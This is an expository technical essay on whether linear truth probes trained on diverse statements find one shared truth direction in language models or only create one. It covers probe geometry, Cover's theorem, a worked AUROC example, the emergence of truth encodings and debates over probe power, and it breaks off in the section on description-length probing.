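# Do probes trained on diverse data find a single truth direction in language models, or create one?

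## What a truth probe is and what a single truth direction would mean

A truth probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict, from the numbers that make up a large language model's internal activity, whether the statement the model is processing is true or false. The simplest probes are linear, meaning they use one direction in the space of those numbers, with true statements towards one end and false statements towards the other. Researchers call this a truth direction. When they train one probe on many kinds of statement together (city facts, arithmetic, the plots of novels), they often get a single direction that separates true from false statements of every kind.

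Researchers disagree about what it means when a probe trained on diverse data yields a single truth direction. The model may have one general marker of truth, which the probe has found. Or training the probe may have created a direction that the model itself doesn't use. Much of the interest in this question comes from lie detection, where a probe would have to work on lies unlike any in its training data.

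### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and then gives a probability for every possible next token. Each layer has two steps, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. First, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so in "New Orleans is in" the vector for the last word can hold information about New Orleans. Then a small neural network processes each token's vector separately.

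Neither step replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, and the running total is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the total after n layers as a sum of this form:

hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

Here h₀ is the token's starting vector, aₖ and mₖ are the vectors added by layer k's attention step and small network, and hₙ is the token's activation at layer n. Because layers add to the stream, information from an early layer can still be present many layers later.

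These vectors contain 4,096 numbers each in the two 32-layer models that Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, and 8,192 in the main Llama model in Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues' *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026). A probe usually reads one vector, so its builder has to choose a layer and a token. The choice of layer matters a good deal. On Llama-2-7B, Azaria and Mitchell's average accuracy was 71% at the last layer and 83% at the middle one.

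In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran an experiment to choose which token to probe. They gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true or false. Then they swapped in activations, one at a time, from a run in which the city was Toronto, and measured how far each swap moved the verdict from FALSE towards TRUE. Swaps moved the verdict when made at the city name, at the statement's last word and full stop, or just before the answer. They trained their probes on activations at the full stop, where the model has processed the whole statement but has not yet begun its answer.

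### How to fit and score a linear probe

A linear probe is a vector w with as many entries as the activation x. It scores x by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The result, w·x, measures how far x lies along w, and the probe labels a statement true if this score is above some threshold. Researchers train the probe by using statements whose truth value they know to choose w.

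The quickest way to find the direction w is the difference of means, which subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. Logistic regression, which takes more work, converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), and adjusts w and the offset b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible.

Difference of means and logistic regression can find different directions, for a reason Marks and Tegmark explain. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and truth affects only the first, which is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Suppose also that the statement's length, which is unrelated to its truth, shifts both numbers by −2, 0 or +2 for short, medium and long statements. True statements are then at (−1, −2), (1, 0) and (3, 2), and false ones at (−3, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 2). The difference of means is (2, 0), which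 is exactly how truth moves the activation, but it classifies poorly because a long false statement scores the same as a medium-length true one. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), which cancels out the effect of length and classifies all six correctly. The direction that classifies best therefore depends on what else varies in the training data, and need not be the direction in which truth moves the activation.

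Besides accuracy, the other common measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose three true statements score 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and −1.3. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true–false pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. With the threshold at zero, accuracy is four out of five. Adding 2 to every score puts all five statements above zero, which lowers accuracy to three out of five, but the AUROC stays the same because it depends only on the order of the scores. Reversing the sign of every score changes the AUROC to 1/6. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the scores rank true statements above false ones no better than chance, and an AUROC near 0 means that they separate the two well but in reverse order.

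Accuracy and AUROC differed when Azaria and Mitchell tested their classifier on 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7B, one of the models they studied. At the best layer, accuracy was only 64%, though the AUROC was 0.76. The classifier called about 70% of the sentences true, when a little under half were. After they raised the threshold, using part of the data to choose it, accuracy rose to 71%.

### Truth, belief and lying

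The labels in most training sets record whether a statement is true, but people often want a probe to detect whether the model believes the statement or is lying. Papers conflate these. Marks and Tegmark define truth as factuality and exclude deception and compliance, such as when a user asks for a wrong answer and the model writes that Paris is in Egypt. But they say the purpose of this line of work is to determine what a model believes. Azaria and Mitchell used factual labels but wrote about what the model "believes" (their quotation marks) and put lying in their title.

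The mixture does little harm with easy facts, because a capable model should get them right, but it matters when the model makes a mistake. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of Tiztoutine, a town in Morocco. Once a model has written that the town is "located in the republic of", it cannot finish the sentence correctly, because Morocco is a kingdom, and it writes "Niger". The sentence is false, but it isn't a lie. Conversely, a model with a mistaken belief could try to mislead someone and accidentally state the truth. Deception is also broader than lying, since a speaker can mislead using only true statements.

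Belief is the hardest of these to pin down. Herrmann and Levinstein count an internal representation as belief-like to the degree that it meets four conditions:

- accuracy on matters where the model should know the answer;
- coherence, for instance across rewordings of the same claim;
- uniformity across subjects;
- use, meaning that the model draws on the representation when it decides what to output.

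A lie is a statement that the model believes to be false. Since a language model can play almost any character, this definition has to specify whose belief counts. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) use the belief of the default assistant, which they define as the answer it gives consistently over five samples when it has no incentive to lie. By their definition, a model that plays a conspiracy theorist and says that the 1969 Moon landing was staged is lying, even though the statement suits the character. Their reason is practical, since the user reads the same falsehood either way, but one could reasonably refuse to call this a lie. They also discard every question that the default assistant gets wrong, so truth and default belief always coincide in their persona data, and a probe that does well on it might be detecting either.

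A test that separates the two needs cases in which models "verifiably believe the opposite of what they say" (Cooney, 2026, *Did you lie?*). Many datasets instead contain responses prepared in advance, so the model reads a falsehood it did not choose to say. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) acknowledges that this makes the word "lie" even less clear.

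### Three explanations for one probe

The idea of looking inside the model came partly from Azaria and Mitchell's argument that a model must have some internal notion of truth to predict what comes next. After "The sun orbits the Earth", for instance, a text is likely to go on to say that this is an old misconception. They collected 6,084 statements on six topics and always tested their classifier on a topic left out of its training. Average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama-2-7B. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it did not yield a direction. Other groups were using linear probes at about the same time, and Marks and Tegmark asked whether models have a "unified representation of truth" across topics and sentence forms. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models they studied, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers labelled statements about the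 meanings of Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had by then shown that earlier probes failed in very basic ways, for example on sentences containing "not".

Suppose, then, that one probe works on many domains, a domain being one kind of statement. Why does it work?

The model may have a shared direction, meaning that for any kind of statement, it computes something that amounts to "true" or "false" and adds the result to the residual stream along the same vector. In that case, the probe has found that vector.

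The probe may also have added up several domain-specific directions. For example, a model might mark city statements on the first number of the activation, with +1 for true and −1 for false, and arithmetic statements likewise on the second, leaving the other number at zero. A probe trained on both can choose w = (1, 1). A true city statement at (1, 0) then scores 1, a true sum at (0, 1) scores 1, and every false statement scores −1. The probe classifies every statement correctly, even though the model has two separate truth directions and (1, 1) is neither of them. If the model marks a third kind of statement on a third number, this probe will be at chance on it. The Spanish result counts against the purest form of this explanation, because the probe was trained only on numbers and had no translation data from which to add a second direction.

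That result does not rule out a confounder, some other property that goes along with truth in all the domains. The most obvious candidate is how probable the text is. The correlation between truth and the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the statement was 0.85 for city facts and 0.95 for Spanish translations, so a probe that measured only how probable a statement was would look like a decent truth probe on both. Marks and Tegmark designed some of their data to detect this, but other confounders are harder to detect. Researchers can only train on claims that are settled and unambiguous, and Herrmann and Levinstein point out that, among such claims, the true ones are also the ones that are easy to verify online, that most Westerners believe, and that scientists accept. Marks and Tegmark concede that their data cannot be used to distinguish truth from "commonly believed". For lie detectors,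 von Klinski and colleagues add two more possible confounders, agreement with whatever persona the model is playing and compliance with instructions.

Pooled training, in which one probe learns from several domains at once, only partly prevents the probe from relying on other properties that correlate with truth. It pushes the probe away from a property that correlates positively with truth in one domain and negatively in another, but does nothing to remove a property that correlates positively with truth in every domain in the pool.

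The explanations can also be true at the same time. Ying and colleagues propose that a model has some directions that represent truth in every domain, some that do so in a few domains, and some that do so in only one. They suggest that a probe trained on a single domain may pick up a blend of these directions.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

The term "truth direction" tends to be used for two claims. The weak claim is that some vector separates true from false statements in the pooled data. Researchers can establish this by training a probe on several domains and testing it on new statements from those same domains. The claim would hold if the domains shared a truth direction, but also if the vector were a sum of separate directions or tracked a common confounder. The strong claim is that the model represents truth along one shared direction, including in domains the probe never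 saw. Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition is close to this claim. Their condition would fail even if truth lay along the same axis in every domain but its sign flipped with the subject, because they would count that as a different scheme.

It is easy to mistake the weak claim for the strong one. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, present uniformity as a finding because "training on diverse data yields domain-consistent truth directions". But diverse training would yield such a direction even from a model that has only separate markers, as the (1, 1) probe shows. Ying and colleagues likewise take the success of a probe trained on all their domains as confirmation that general directions exist. They say openly that they count a direction as a truth direction purely because of what one can read off it. The (1, 1) direction meets that definition, so the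 inference is close to automatic. In their discussion, they allow that the general directions may be superpositions of domain-specific ones, and that only the domain-specific ones affect what the model outputs. The general directions may therefore exist only in the weak sense.

Saying that a model "represents" truth can mean that information about truth is available in its activations, or that the model also uses that information. A good probe score shows only the first, because the probe and the model are trained separately, as Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers*. Barez and colleagues define a feature as having an effect on behaviour, and Herrmann and Levinstein require that the model use the information. Under the stricter meaning, the strong claim that a model represents truth along a single direction needs evidence from interventions as well as from unseen domains.

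The weak claim is enough for a lie detector used only on the kinds of lie it was trained on. A detector meant to catch a kind of lie that nobody anticipated will work only if the strong claim is true, or if a confounder happens to correlate with truth for that kind of lie too.

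## What geometry alone allows a linear probe to find

A linear probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with how a language model represents truth. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a flat boundary can split a few thousand points into almost any two groups, so a perfect score on the training data is very weak evidence that the probe has found a truth direction. One direction can also combine many unrelated ones, as in the probe (1, 1) for cities and arithmetic, so a probe can score well on new statements even if the model has no single truth direction.

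### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

There are 2ᴺ ways to label N points in d dimensions as true or false. Cover's *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (1965) is the usual reference for how many of these labelings a linear probe can reproduce without error, though the count is older. Cover traced the proof to the geometer Ludwig Schläfli in an earlier report, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964).

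The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no d of them are linearly dependent. In three dimensions, for example, no three points may lie on one plane through the origin. Points scattered at random almost always meet this condition. For a probe with its threshold at zero, the number of labellings it can fit is then

C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

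Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. Suppose a probe fits some labelling of the first N points. If its boundary can pass through the new point while still fitting the others, a slight tilt puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling extends to two new ones. Otherwise it extends to one. Forcing the boundary through a point removes one dimension, so C(N, d−1) of the old labellings extend to two. Hence C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and repeating this step gives the formula.

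When N is at most d, the formula gives 2ᴺ, so a probe can fit every labelling. When N = 2d, a probe can fit exactly half of them. For example, four points in a plane have 16 labellings, and a line through the origin can reproduce 8. An offset in the probe works like one extra dimension and hardly matters when d is large. As d grows, the fraction of labellings a probe can fit drops more sharply around N/d = 2. In 8,192 dimensions, a linear probe can fit about 99.9% of the labellings of 16,000 points but fewer than 0.1% of the labellings of 16,800.

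Ying and colleagues used about 4,800 definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements, with activations in 8,192 dimensions. If those activations are in general position, a linear probe can fit their labels perfectly, whether the labels are the true ones or random. Azaria and Mitchell used 6,084 statements in 4,096 dimensions, which is also far enough below twice the number of dimensions that a linear probe could fit almost any labelling.

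The theorem is enough to show that a perfect training score is no evidence that the model represents what the labels describe. 37steps' post *curse of dimensionality* calls this kind of theory "almost of no use to pattern recognition" because it treats all labellings as equally probable, which they never are in practice. That is a fair objection to using the theorem to predict how well a probe will do.

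### Effective dimensions

The figure of 8,192 may overstate how much room a probe has. Activations vary a great deal along a few directions and very little along most others. Ying and colleagues put the effective dimensionality of their data at fewer than 100 in one passage and fewer than 200 in another. A standard measure, which *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) defines, is the participation ratio:

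PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Here λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the activations along their principal directions, which are perpendicular to one another. The ratio is d if all d variances are equal, and 1 if only one is above zero.

If the activations occupied only 100 dimensions, a probe could fit half the possible labellings of 200 points but almost none of the labellings of 4,800. A perfect training score on 4,800 statements would then be good evidence that the labels follow some pattern in the activations.

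However, data with a low participation ratio can still vary in every dimension. Suppose the variance is 1 along 50 directions and 0.001 along the remaining 8,142. The participation ratio is about 68, yet the points spread through all 8,192 dimensions, and the theorem applies in full. A probe can fit random labels by putting very large weights on the low-variance directions. A stronger penalty on large weights during training limits this, but Ying and colleagues chose a weak one for their main model. Discarding the low-variance directions could also lose information about truth, because in their data true and false statements mix along the directions of highest variance and separate along lower-variance ones. Researchers therefore train a probe on random labels to measure how many labellings it can fit in practice.

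### Why new statements are not enough

Researchers usually guard against memorisation by testing a probe on statements it has not seen. If the labels are assigned by coin toss, a new statement's label is unrelated to the training data, so the probe will be right about half the time however well it fitted that data.

Cover's 1964 report shows how loosely random labels constrain a probe. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if some boundaries that fit the training data put it on one side and others put it on the other. With N training points in d dimensions, where d is large, nearly every new point is ambiguous until N passes 2d. The ambiguous share then falls slowly, roughly as 1/(N/d − 1), so it is still a third with four training points per dimension. Cover adds that real categories tend to bunch together and that training tends to place the boundary midway between them. The calculation ignores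 both tendencies, and they let a probe succeed on new statements. So if a probe correctly classifies 95% of a large set of new statements that are not near copies of the training statements, it has found a real pattern that connects activations with truth.

The pattern need not be the same in every domain, though, since a probe that has added up separate directions passes this test too.

Cover's theorem also shows how easily such a probe can exist, if we apply it to the directions instead of the statements. Suppose each of k domains has its own truth direction, and treat these k vectors as the points. A probe ranks true statements above false ones in every domain if its dot product with each vector is positive. Making all the products positive is one way of labelling k points, and a linear probe can fit any labelling when k is at most d. A probe could therefore also rank true statements higher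 for cities and lower for arithmetic. If the directions are random, a theorem by James Wendel, which Cover cites, gives the chance that some probe has a positive product with all of them. That chance is 1 up to k = d and still one half at k = 2d. With 100 usable dimensions, a suitable probe would certainly exist for 100 unrelated domains, many more than the seven that Ying and colleagues pooled.

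Finding one direction that works to some degree in every training domain is therefore not a discovery about the model, because geometry guarantees that such a direction exists. Geometry does not guarantee that the direction works well, and a worked example shows how well it can perform.

### A worked example

Suppose that the activation of a statement from domain i is

x = y(g u + s vᵢ) + ε

where y is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The vector u is a direction that all domains share, and vᵢ is a direction that only domain i uses. All these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The numbers g and s set how far truth moves the activation along the shared direction and along the domain's own direction. The last term, ε, is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If g = 0, there is no shared direction.

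Now train a difference-of-means probe on k domains, with equal numbers of true and false statements from each. In domain i, the average true activation is g u + s vᵢ and the average false one is its negative. Averaging over the domains and halving the difference (which changes no ranking) gives

w = g u + (s/k)(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ)

Averaging leaves the shared part unchanged and shrinks each domain's own part to s/k. The squared length of w is g² + s²/k.

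A new statement from one of the k training domains has an average score of y(g² + s²/k). A statement from a domain outside the pool has an average score of only y g², because its own direction is perpendicular to everything in w. In both cases the noise in the score has a standard deviation equal to the length of w. When true and false scores both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the AUROC is Φ(gap / (√2 × standard deviation)), where the gap is the distance between the two averages and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This gives

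AUROC on the training domains = Φ(√(2(g² + s²/k)))

AUROC on a new domain = Φ(√2 g² / √(g² + s²/k))

With s = 3, a pool of five domains and no shared direction, the probe has an AUROC of 0.97 on new statements from those domains and 0.50, which is chance, on a sixth domain. Adding a shared direction of strength g = 1 raises these to 0.99 and 0.80. The AUROC on the pooled domains differs by only 0.02, even though the model has a shared direction in only one of the two cases. Larger and smaller pools give the following AUROCs.

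| Domains in the pool | No shared direction, training domains | No shared direction, new domain | Shared direction, training domains | Shared direction, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Training on more domains brings the probe closer to a shared direction if one exists. The angle between w and u shrinks from 72° with one domain to 25° with forty, and the AUROC on a new domain rises from 0.67 to 0.90, close to its ceiling of 0.92. If there is no shared direction, training on pooled data creates one that works only on the domains in the pool.

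The substitute weakens as the pool grows, and a better training method would not prevent this. Because w is the average of the k domains' truth vectors, no probe of length 1 can separate true from false by more, on average over the domains, than one that points along w. At forty domains the AUROCs on the pool are 0.75 and 0.94, but this difference can serve as a test only if s is known. A probe trained and tested on a single domain has an AUROC of 1.00 whether s is 3 or 8.5, and with s = 8.5 a pool of forty unrelated domains gives 0.97. A researcher therefore cannot infer the size of s from near-perfect scores within each domain.

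The example also weakens two arguments against a shared direction. With g = 1 and s = 3, the truth vectors of any two domains have a cosine similarity of only 0.1 (perpendicular vectors have a similarity of 0), and a probe trained on one domain has an AUROC of 0.67 on another. A shared direction can therefore exist even when probes are nearly perpendicular and transfer poorly from one domain to another. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) also found, in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, that a probe trained on all their tasks did about as well as the sum of separately trained probes. They take this to confirm that the separate directions are close to perpendicular, since overlapping ones would interfere. In the worked example, however, the sum of the separate probes is exactly k times the pooled probe, whatever the value of g. The match need not be exact for their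 probes, which used logistic regression, but the finding is weak evidence either way.

### Where the example is too simple

The most important assumption is that the domains' own directions are perpendicular, but real domains can partly overlap. Suppose again that five domains share no direction, but that the new domain's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with that of one domain in the pool. The AUROC on the new domain is then 0.83, higher than the 0.80 that a real shared direction gave. Success on one new domain may therefore mean only that it resembles a domain in the pool, so the test is more convincing the less the new domain resembles the old ones. Overlap can also lower the AUROC. If there is a shared direction of strength 1 but the new domain's own direction is the exact opposite of one in the pool, the AUROC falls to 0.25, which means the probe ranks most pairs in the wrong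 order.

The example also assumes unlimited training data. With 4,800 statements and 8,192 equally noisy dimensions, random error in w would lower the AUROC from 0.97 to about 0.91. With 100 noisy dimensions, the drop would be negligible. Real noise is much stronger in some directions than in others, and logistic regression can use this difference to cancel some of the noise, as it cancelled the effect of length in Marks and Tegmark's example. Truth is also unlikely to be equally strong in every domain.

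Finally, nothing in the mathematics makes u a direction for truth. A confounder common to all the domains would produce the same numbers.

### Why a model might form a shared direction

Geometry alone does not determine whether g is zero in real models. Predicting text does not obviously require a general marker of truth, but Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose a reason why a model trained only on that task might acquire one. They suppose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the next sentence better.

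One study of this used a very small transformer (the type of network behind current language models), trained on sequences of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". In a fraction ρ of the sequences both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. If there are many possible attributes, distinguishing the two kinds of sequence lowers the model's average loss on the last token by H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1−ρ) log₂(1−ρ) bits. The reduction is one bit when half the sequences are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

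The mechanism Ravfogel and colleagues found depends on cancellation. After "France", the network adds a vector for the attribute it has memorised, Paris, and subtracts a vector for the attribute given in the text. The two largely cancel if the text gives Paris, but both remain if it gives Rome. Layer normalisation then rescales every activation to the same length, so a component shared by all sequences ends up larger when the remnants are smaller. Suppose that the shared component has length 1 and that a mismatch leaves perpendicular remnants of length 2. After rescaling to length 1, the shared component is 1 in the true sequence and 1/√5, or about 0.45, in the false one. The remnants differ from fact to fact, but the shared component changes in the same way, so one direction can separate true from false for many facts. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without the normalisation step, no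 linear probe could do this at the attribute token. The network also uses the signal, because the same rescaling makes it more confident in its next prediction after a true statement.

When all parts of a one-layer network were trained with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99, the network memorised the facts within 1,000 batches. A linear truth signal appeared abruptly at around 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the network became less confident in the memorised answer after a false statement. The signal took longer to appear when false sequences were rarer, but it still appeared when one sequence in a thousand was false. With no false sequences, it did not appear in the fully trained network. Small transformers trained on short English sentences went through the same two phases.

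Experiments on a full-sized model, Llama-3-8B, provide some evidence too. When Ravfogel and colleagues put two false sentences before a factual statement about the language someone speaks, the model gave the correct word a probability about 4.5 times lower than after two true sentences. Adding a multiple of the difference between the average true and average false activations tended to raise that probability again. This fits the theory, but a model that only imitates the pattern of its context would also give the correct word a lower probability after false sentences.

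The evidence that falsehoods cluster in ordinary text is more indirect. In 2,913 news articles, 2.1% of the event mentions with a definite label were false, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were independent. But these labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened. If an article accurately reports that a strike did not take place, the strike is labeled "false", so the clustering may partly reflect articles about things that did not happen.

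*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) makes a related proposal that models group writers into personas with common features, some more truthful than others, and use these personas to generalise to new contexts. If the common features include style, a probe might detect the style of a reliable source, such as the formal prose of an encyclopedia. The four-token experiments contain no such cues, so they show that a truth signal can develop without them. However, those experiments count as true whichever attribute most often follows a subject in the training data, so a widespread misconception would also count as true.

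Ravfogel and colleagues trained each English-language network on one relation at a time, such as where people work, and left generalisation between relations to future work. This is the largest gap in their evidence for a single direction. They describe their mechanism as "*one*, and probably not a unique, mechanism" that could produce a truth signal. Their argument favours a direction common to all domains only to the extent that a falsehood about one subject predicts falsehoods about others. If writers who are wrong about vaccines are usually right about capital cities, a model would predict text better by representing accuracy on the two subjects separately, and training to predict text could then produce several domain-specific directions.

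## Experiments with random labels and the dispute over probe power

Random labels can measure a probe's power, but not if researchers toss a coin for every statement, because weak and powerful probes would then both score about 50% on new statements. Hewitt and Liang solved this problem for grammatical labels by tossing the coin once per word instead of once per example. Researchers can also toss it once per domain to test whether a pooled truth probe depends on something the domains share.

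### How a control task works

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from its activation, choosing among 45 tags such as singular noun or adjective. High accuracy might mean that the activations contain the part of speech, or that the probe has learned to identify each word from its activation and assign the tag that usually goes with it.

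To measure how well a probe can memorise in this way, they built a "control task". They picked a random tag for every word in the vocabulary, in roughly the same proportions as the real tags, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. If "dog" gets the adverb tag, for example, it is tagged as an adverb in every sentence, whatever its role. They then trained a probe on these tags and tested it on new sentences. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe can succeed only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. Even a probe that memorises perfectly has to guess on words that were not in the training data.

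Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. High selectivity means the probe does well on the real tags but could not have done so by memorising words.

The activations came from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018 that uses recurrent networks instead of a transformer. Training on about 40,000 sentences gave these results, in per cent for accuracy and percentage points for selectivity:

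| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The network with one hidden layer was more accurate than the linear probe by 0.1 percentage points on real tags and by more than 21 points on random tags. Its small advantage on real tags could therefore come from its greater ability to memorise. The linear probe also memorised a good deal, predicting the right random tag out of 45 for 71.2% of words.

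The results were worse on a harder task, in which the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control task assigned each word a fixed target, which was either the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. A bilinear probe, which multiplies the activations of two words through a matrix of weights, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, a selectivity of 6.6. A network with one hidden layer scored 92.3% and 93.0%, so it learned the arbitrary rule slightly better than the grammar.

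Hewitt and Liang also tried the usual ways of restraining a probe. Small hidden layers raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy, and so did weight decay (a penalty on large weights) of the right strength. Using fewer training sentences helped with part-of-speech tagging but reduced accuracy too much on the dependency task. Dropout, which randomly switches off some inputs during training, was the most popular method at the time but did not reliably raise selectivity. It increased the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7 but lowered both networks' selectivity on part-of-speech tagging. Stopping training early helped the networks on the dependency task but made little difference to tagging.

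Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer is closer to the input, so a probe can more easily identify the word and use that to guess the tag. A probe on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors had a selectivity of only 20.6 but an accuracy of 96.3%, so judged by accuracy alone, the second layer would seem to have gained almost nothing from training.

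### Simple probes or powerful ones

These results favour simple probes. Hewitt and Liang argue that if an activation preserves everything in the sentence, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it, so the probe's success reveals little about the model. A simple probe can succeed only if the model already encodes the answer in a form that is easy to extract. However, a simple probe will miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form, as the bilinear probe seems to have done on the dependency task.

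Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, take the opposite view and recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the activation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label without the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's average loss in bits cannot be lower than H(T | R), so H(T) minus the loss is a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes a property or the probe has merely learned the task, because the two are equivalent.

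Their argument implies that if a model produces different activations for every sentence, its activations for a sentence contain as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, a result they call "stunning". The activations cannot contain more, because the model computes them from the sentence and processing cannot add information about a label. They also cannot contain less, because someone could in principle recover the sentence from them.

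This makes mutual information with truth labels useless as a measure of what a model knows. Anyone with an atlas can tell from the words "Chicago is in Canada" that the statement is false. In a balanced set of settled factual claims, the text therefore contains the full one bit of information about the label, and so do the activations of an untrained network, provided they differ from one statement to the next. A sufficiently powerful probe could itself store the facts needed to label the statements.

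Pimentel and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they compared activations from BERT, an early transformer language model, with fastText vectors, which represent a word in the same way in every sentence. Using probes, they estimated that BERT's activations contained more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. In Basque, their estimate was 0.06 bits lower for BERT than for fastText. In theory, BERT's activations can't contain less information, because they determine the word and therefore its fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from limited data. They conclude that researchers should work out how to measure "ease of extraction", which is close to what advocates of simple probes already wanted to measure.

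They also object to control tasks themselves. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table, so the criterion favours probes that are bad at memorising. This seems odd to them because so much of knowing a language is memory. The objection has less force for truth, because the probe should not need to memorise facts that the model must already have memorised, such as that Chicago is in the United States. Instead of random labels, they propose a control function, which alters the activation, for example by replacing it with a vector for the word alone. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, showed that altering the labels and altering the representations are equivalent controls if the changes are random. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how powerful the probe should be.

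### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information in a way that is compatible with both positions. It starts with the example of an intercepted, encrypted message. In Shannon's theory, the message contains as much information about an enemy's plans as the decrypted text does, because unlimited computation could turn one into the other. But a reader who cannot break the code learns nothing about the plans from it.

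Their measure therefore depends on a set V of permitted predictors, and they call it V-information. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve when it predicts Y from X, and H_V(Y) the lowest it can achieve without X. Then

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this equals mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, it measures how much information a linear probe can use.

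Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and a statement is true exactly when they match. The activation determines the label, so the mutual information between them is one bit. But a linear probe can do no better than assign every statement a probability of one half, so the linear V-information is zero. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers and stores the product as a third, the linear V-information rises to one bit. The mutual information is still one bit, but the model has computed the product that a linear probe needs to read the label.

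Whether a model has a single truth direction is, by definition, a question about linear V-information. A more powerful probe measures a different quantity, so its higher accuracy is no reason to prefer it here.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, use V-information to measure what an activation adds to a simpler baseline. The usual method trains one probe on the activation and another on the baseline, then subtracts the baseline's score from the activation's. This can underrate an activation that contains only the part of the answer missing from the baseline, because the activation alone may score lower. Conditional probing instead trains one probe on the baseline and activation together, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the activation. The difference in performance between these two probes measures the activation's contribution.

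This partly explains the puzzle about ELMo's layers. The usual method, which uses word vectors as the baseline, gave 0.20 bits of usable information about coarse parts of speech for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the first layer's lead came from information already in the word vector. A researcher could similarly condition a truth probe on the probability of the text to see what the activations add.

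### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, allow powerful probes but penalize their complexity. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, only Alice has the labels, and Alice wants to send them in as few bits as possible. If a probe predicts the labels well, she needs few bits to send them. But Bob needs the probe too, so the bits needed to convey it count towards the total.

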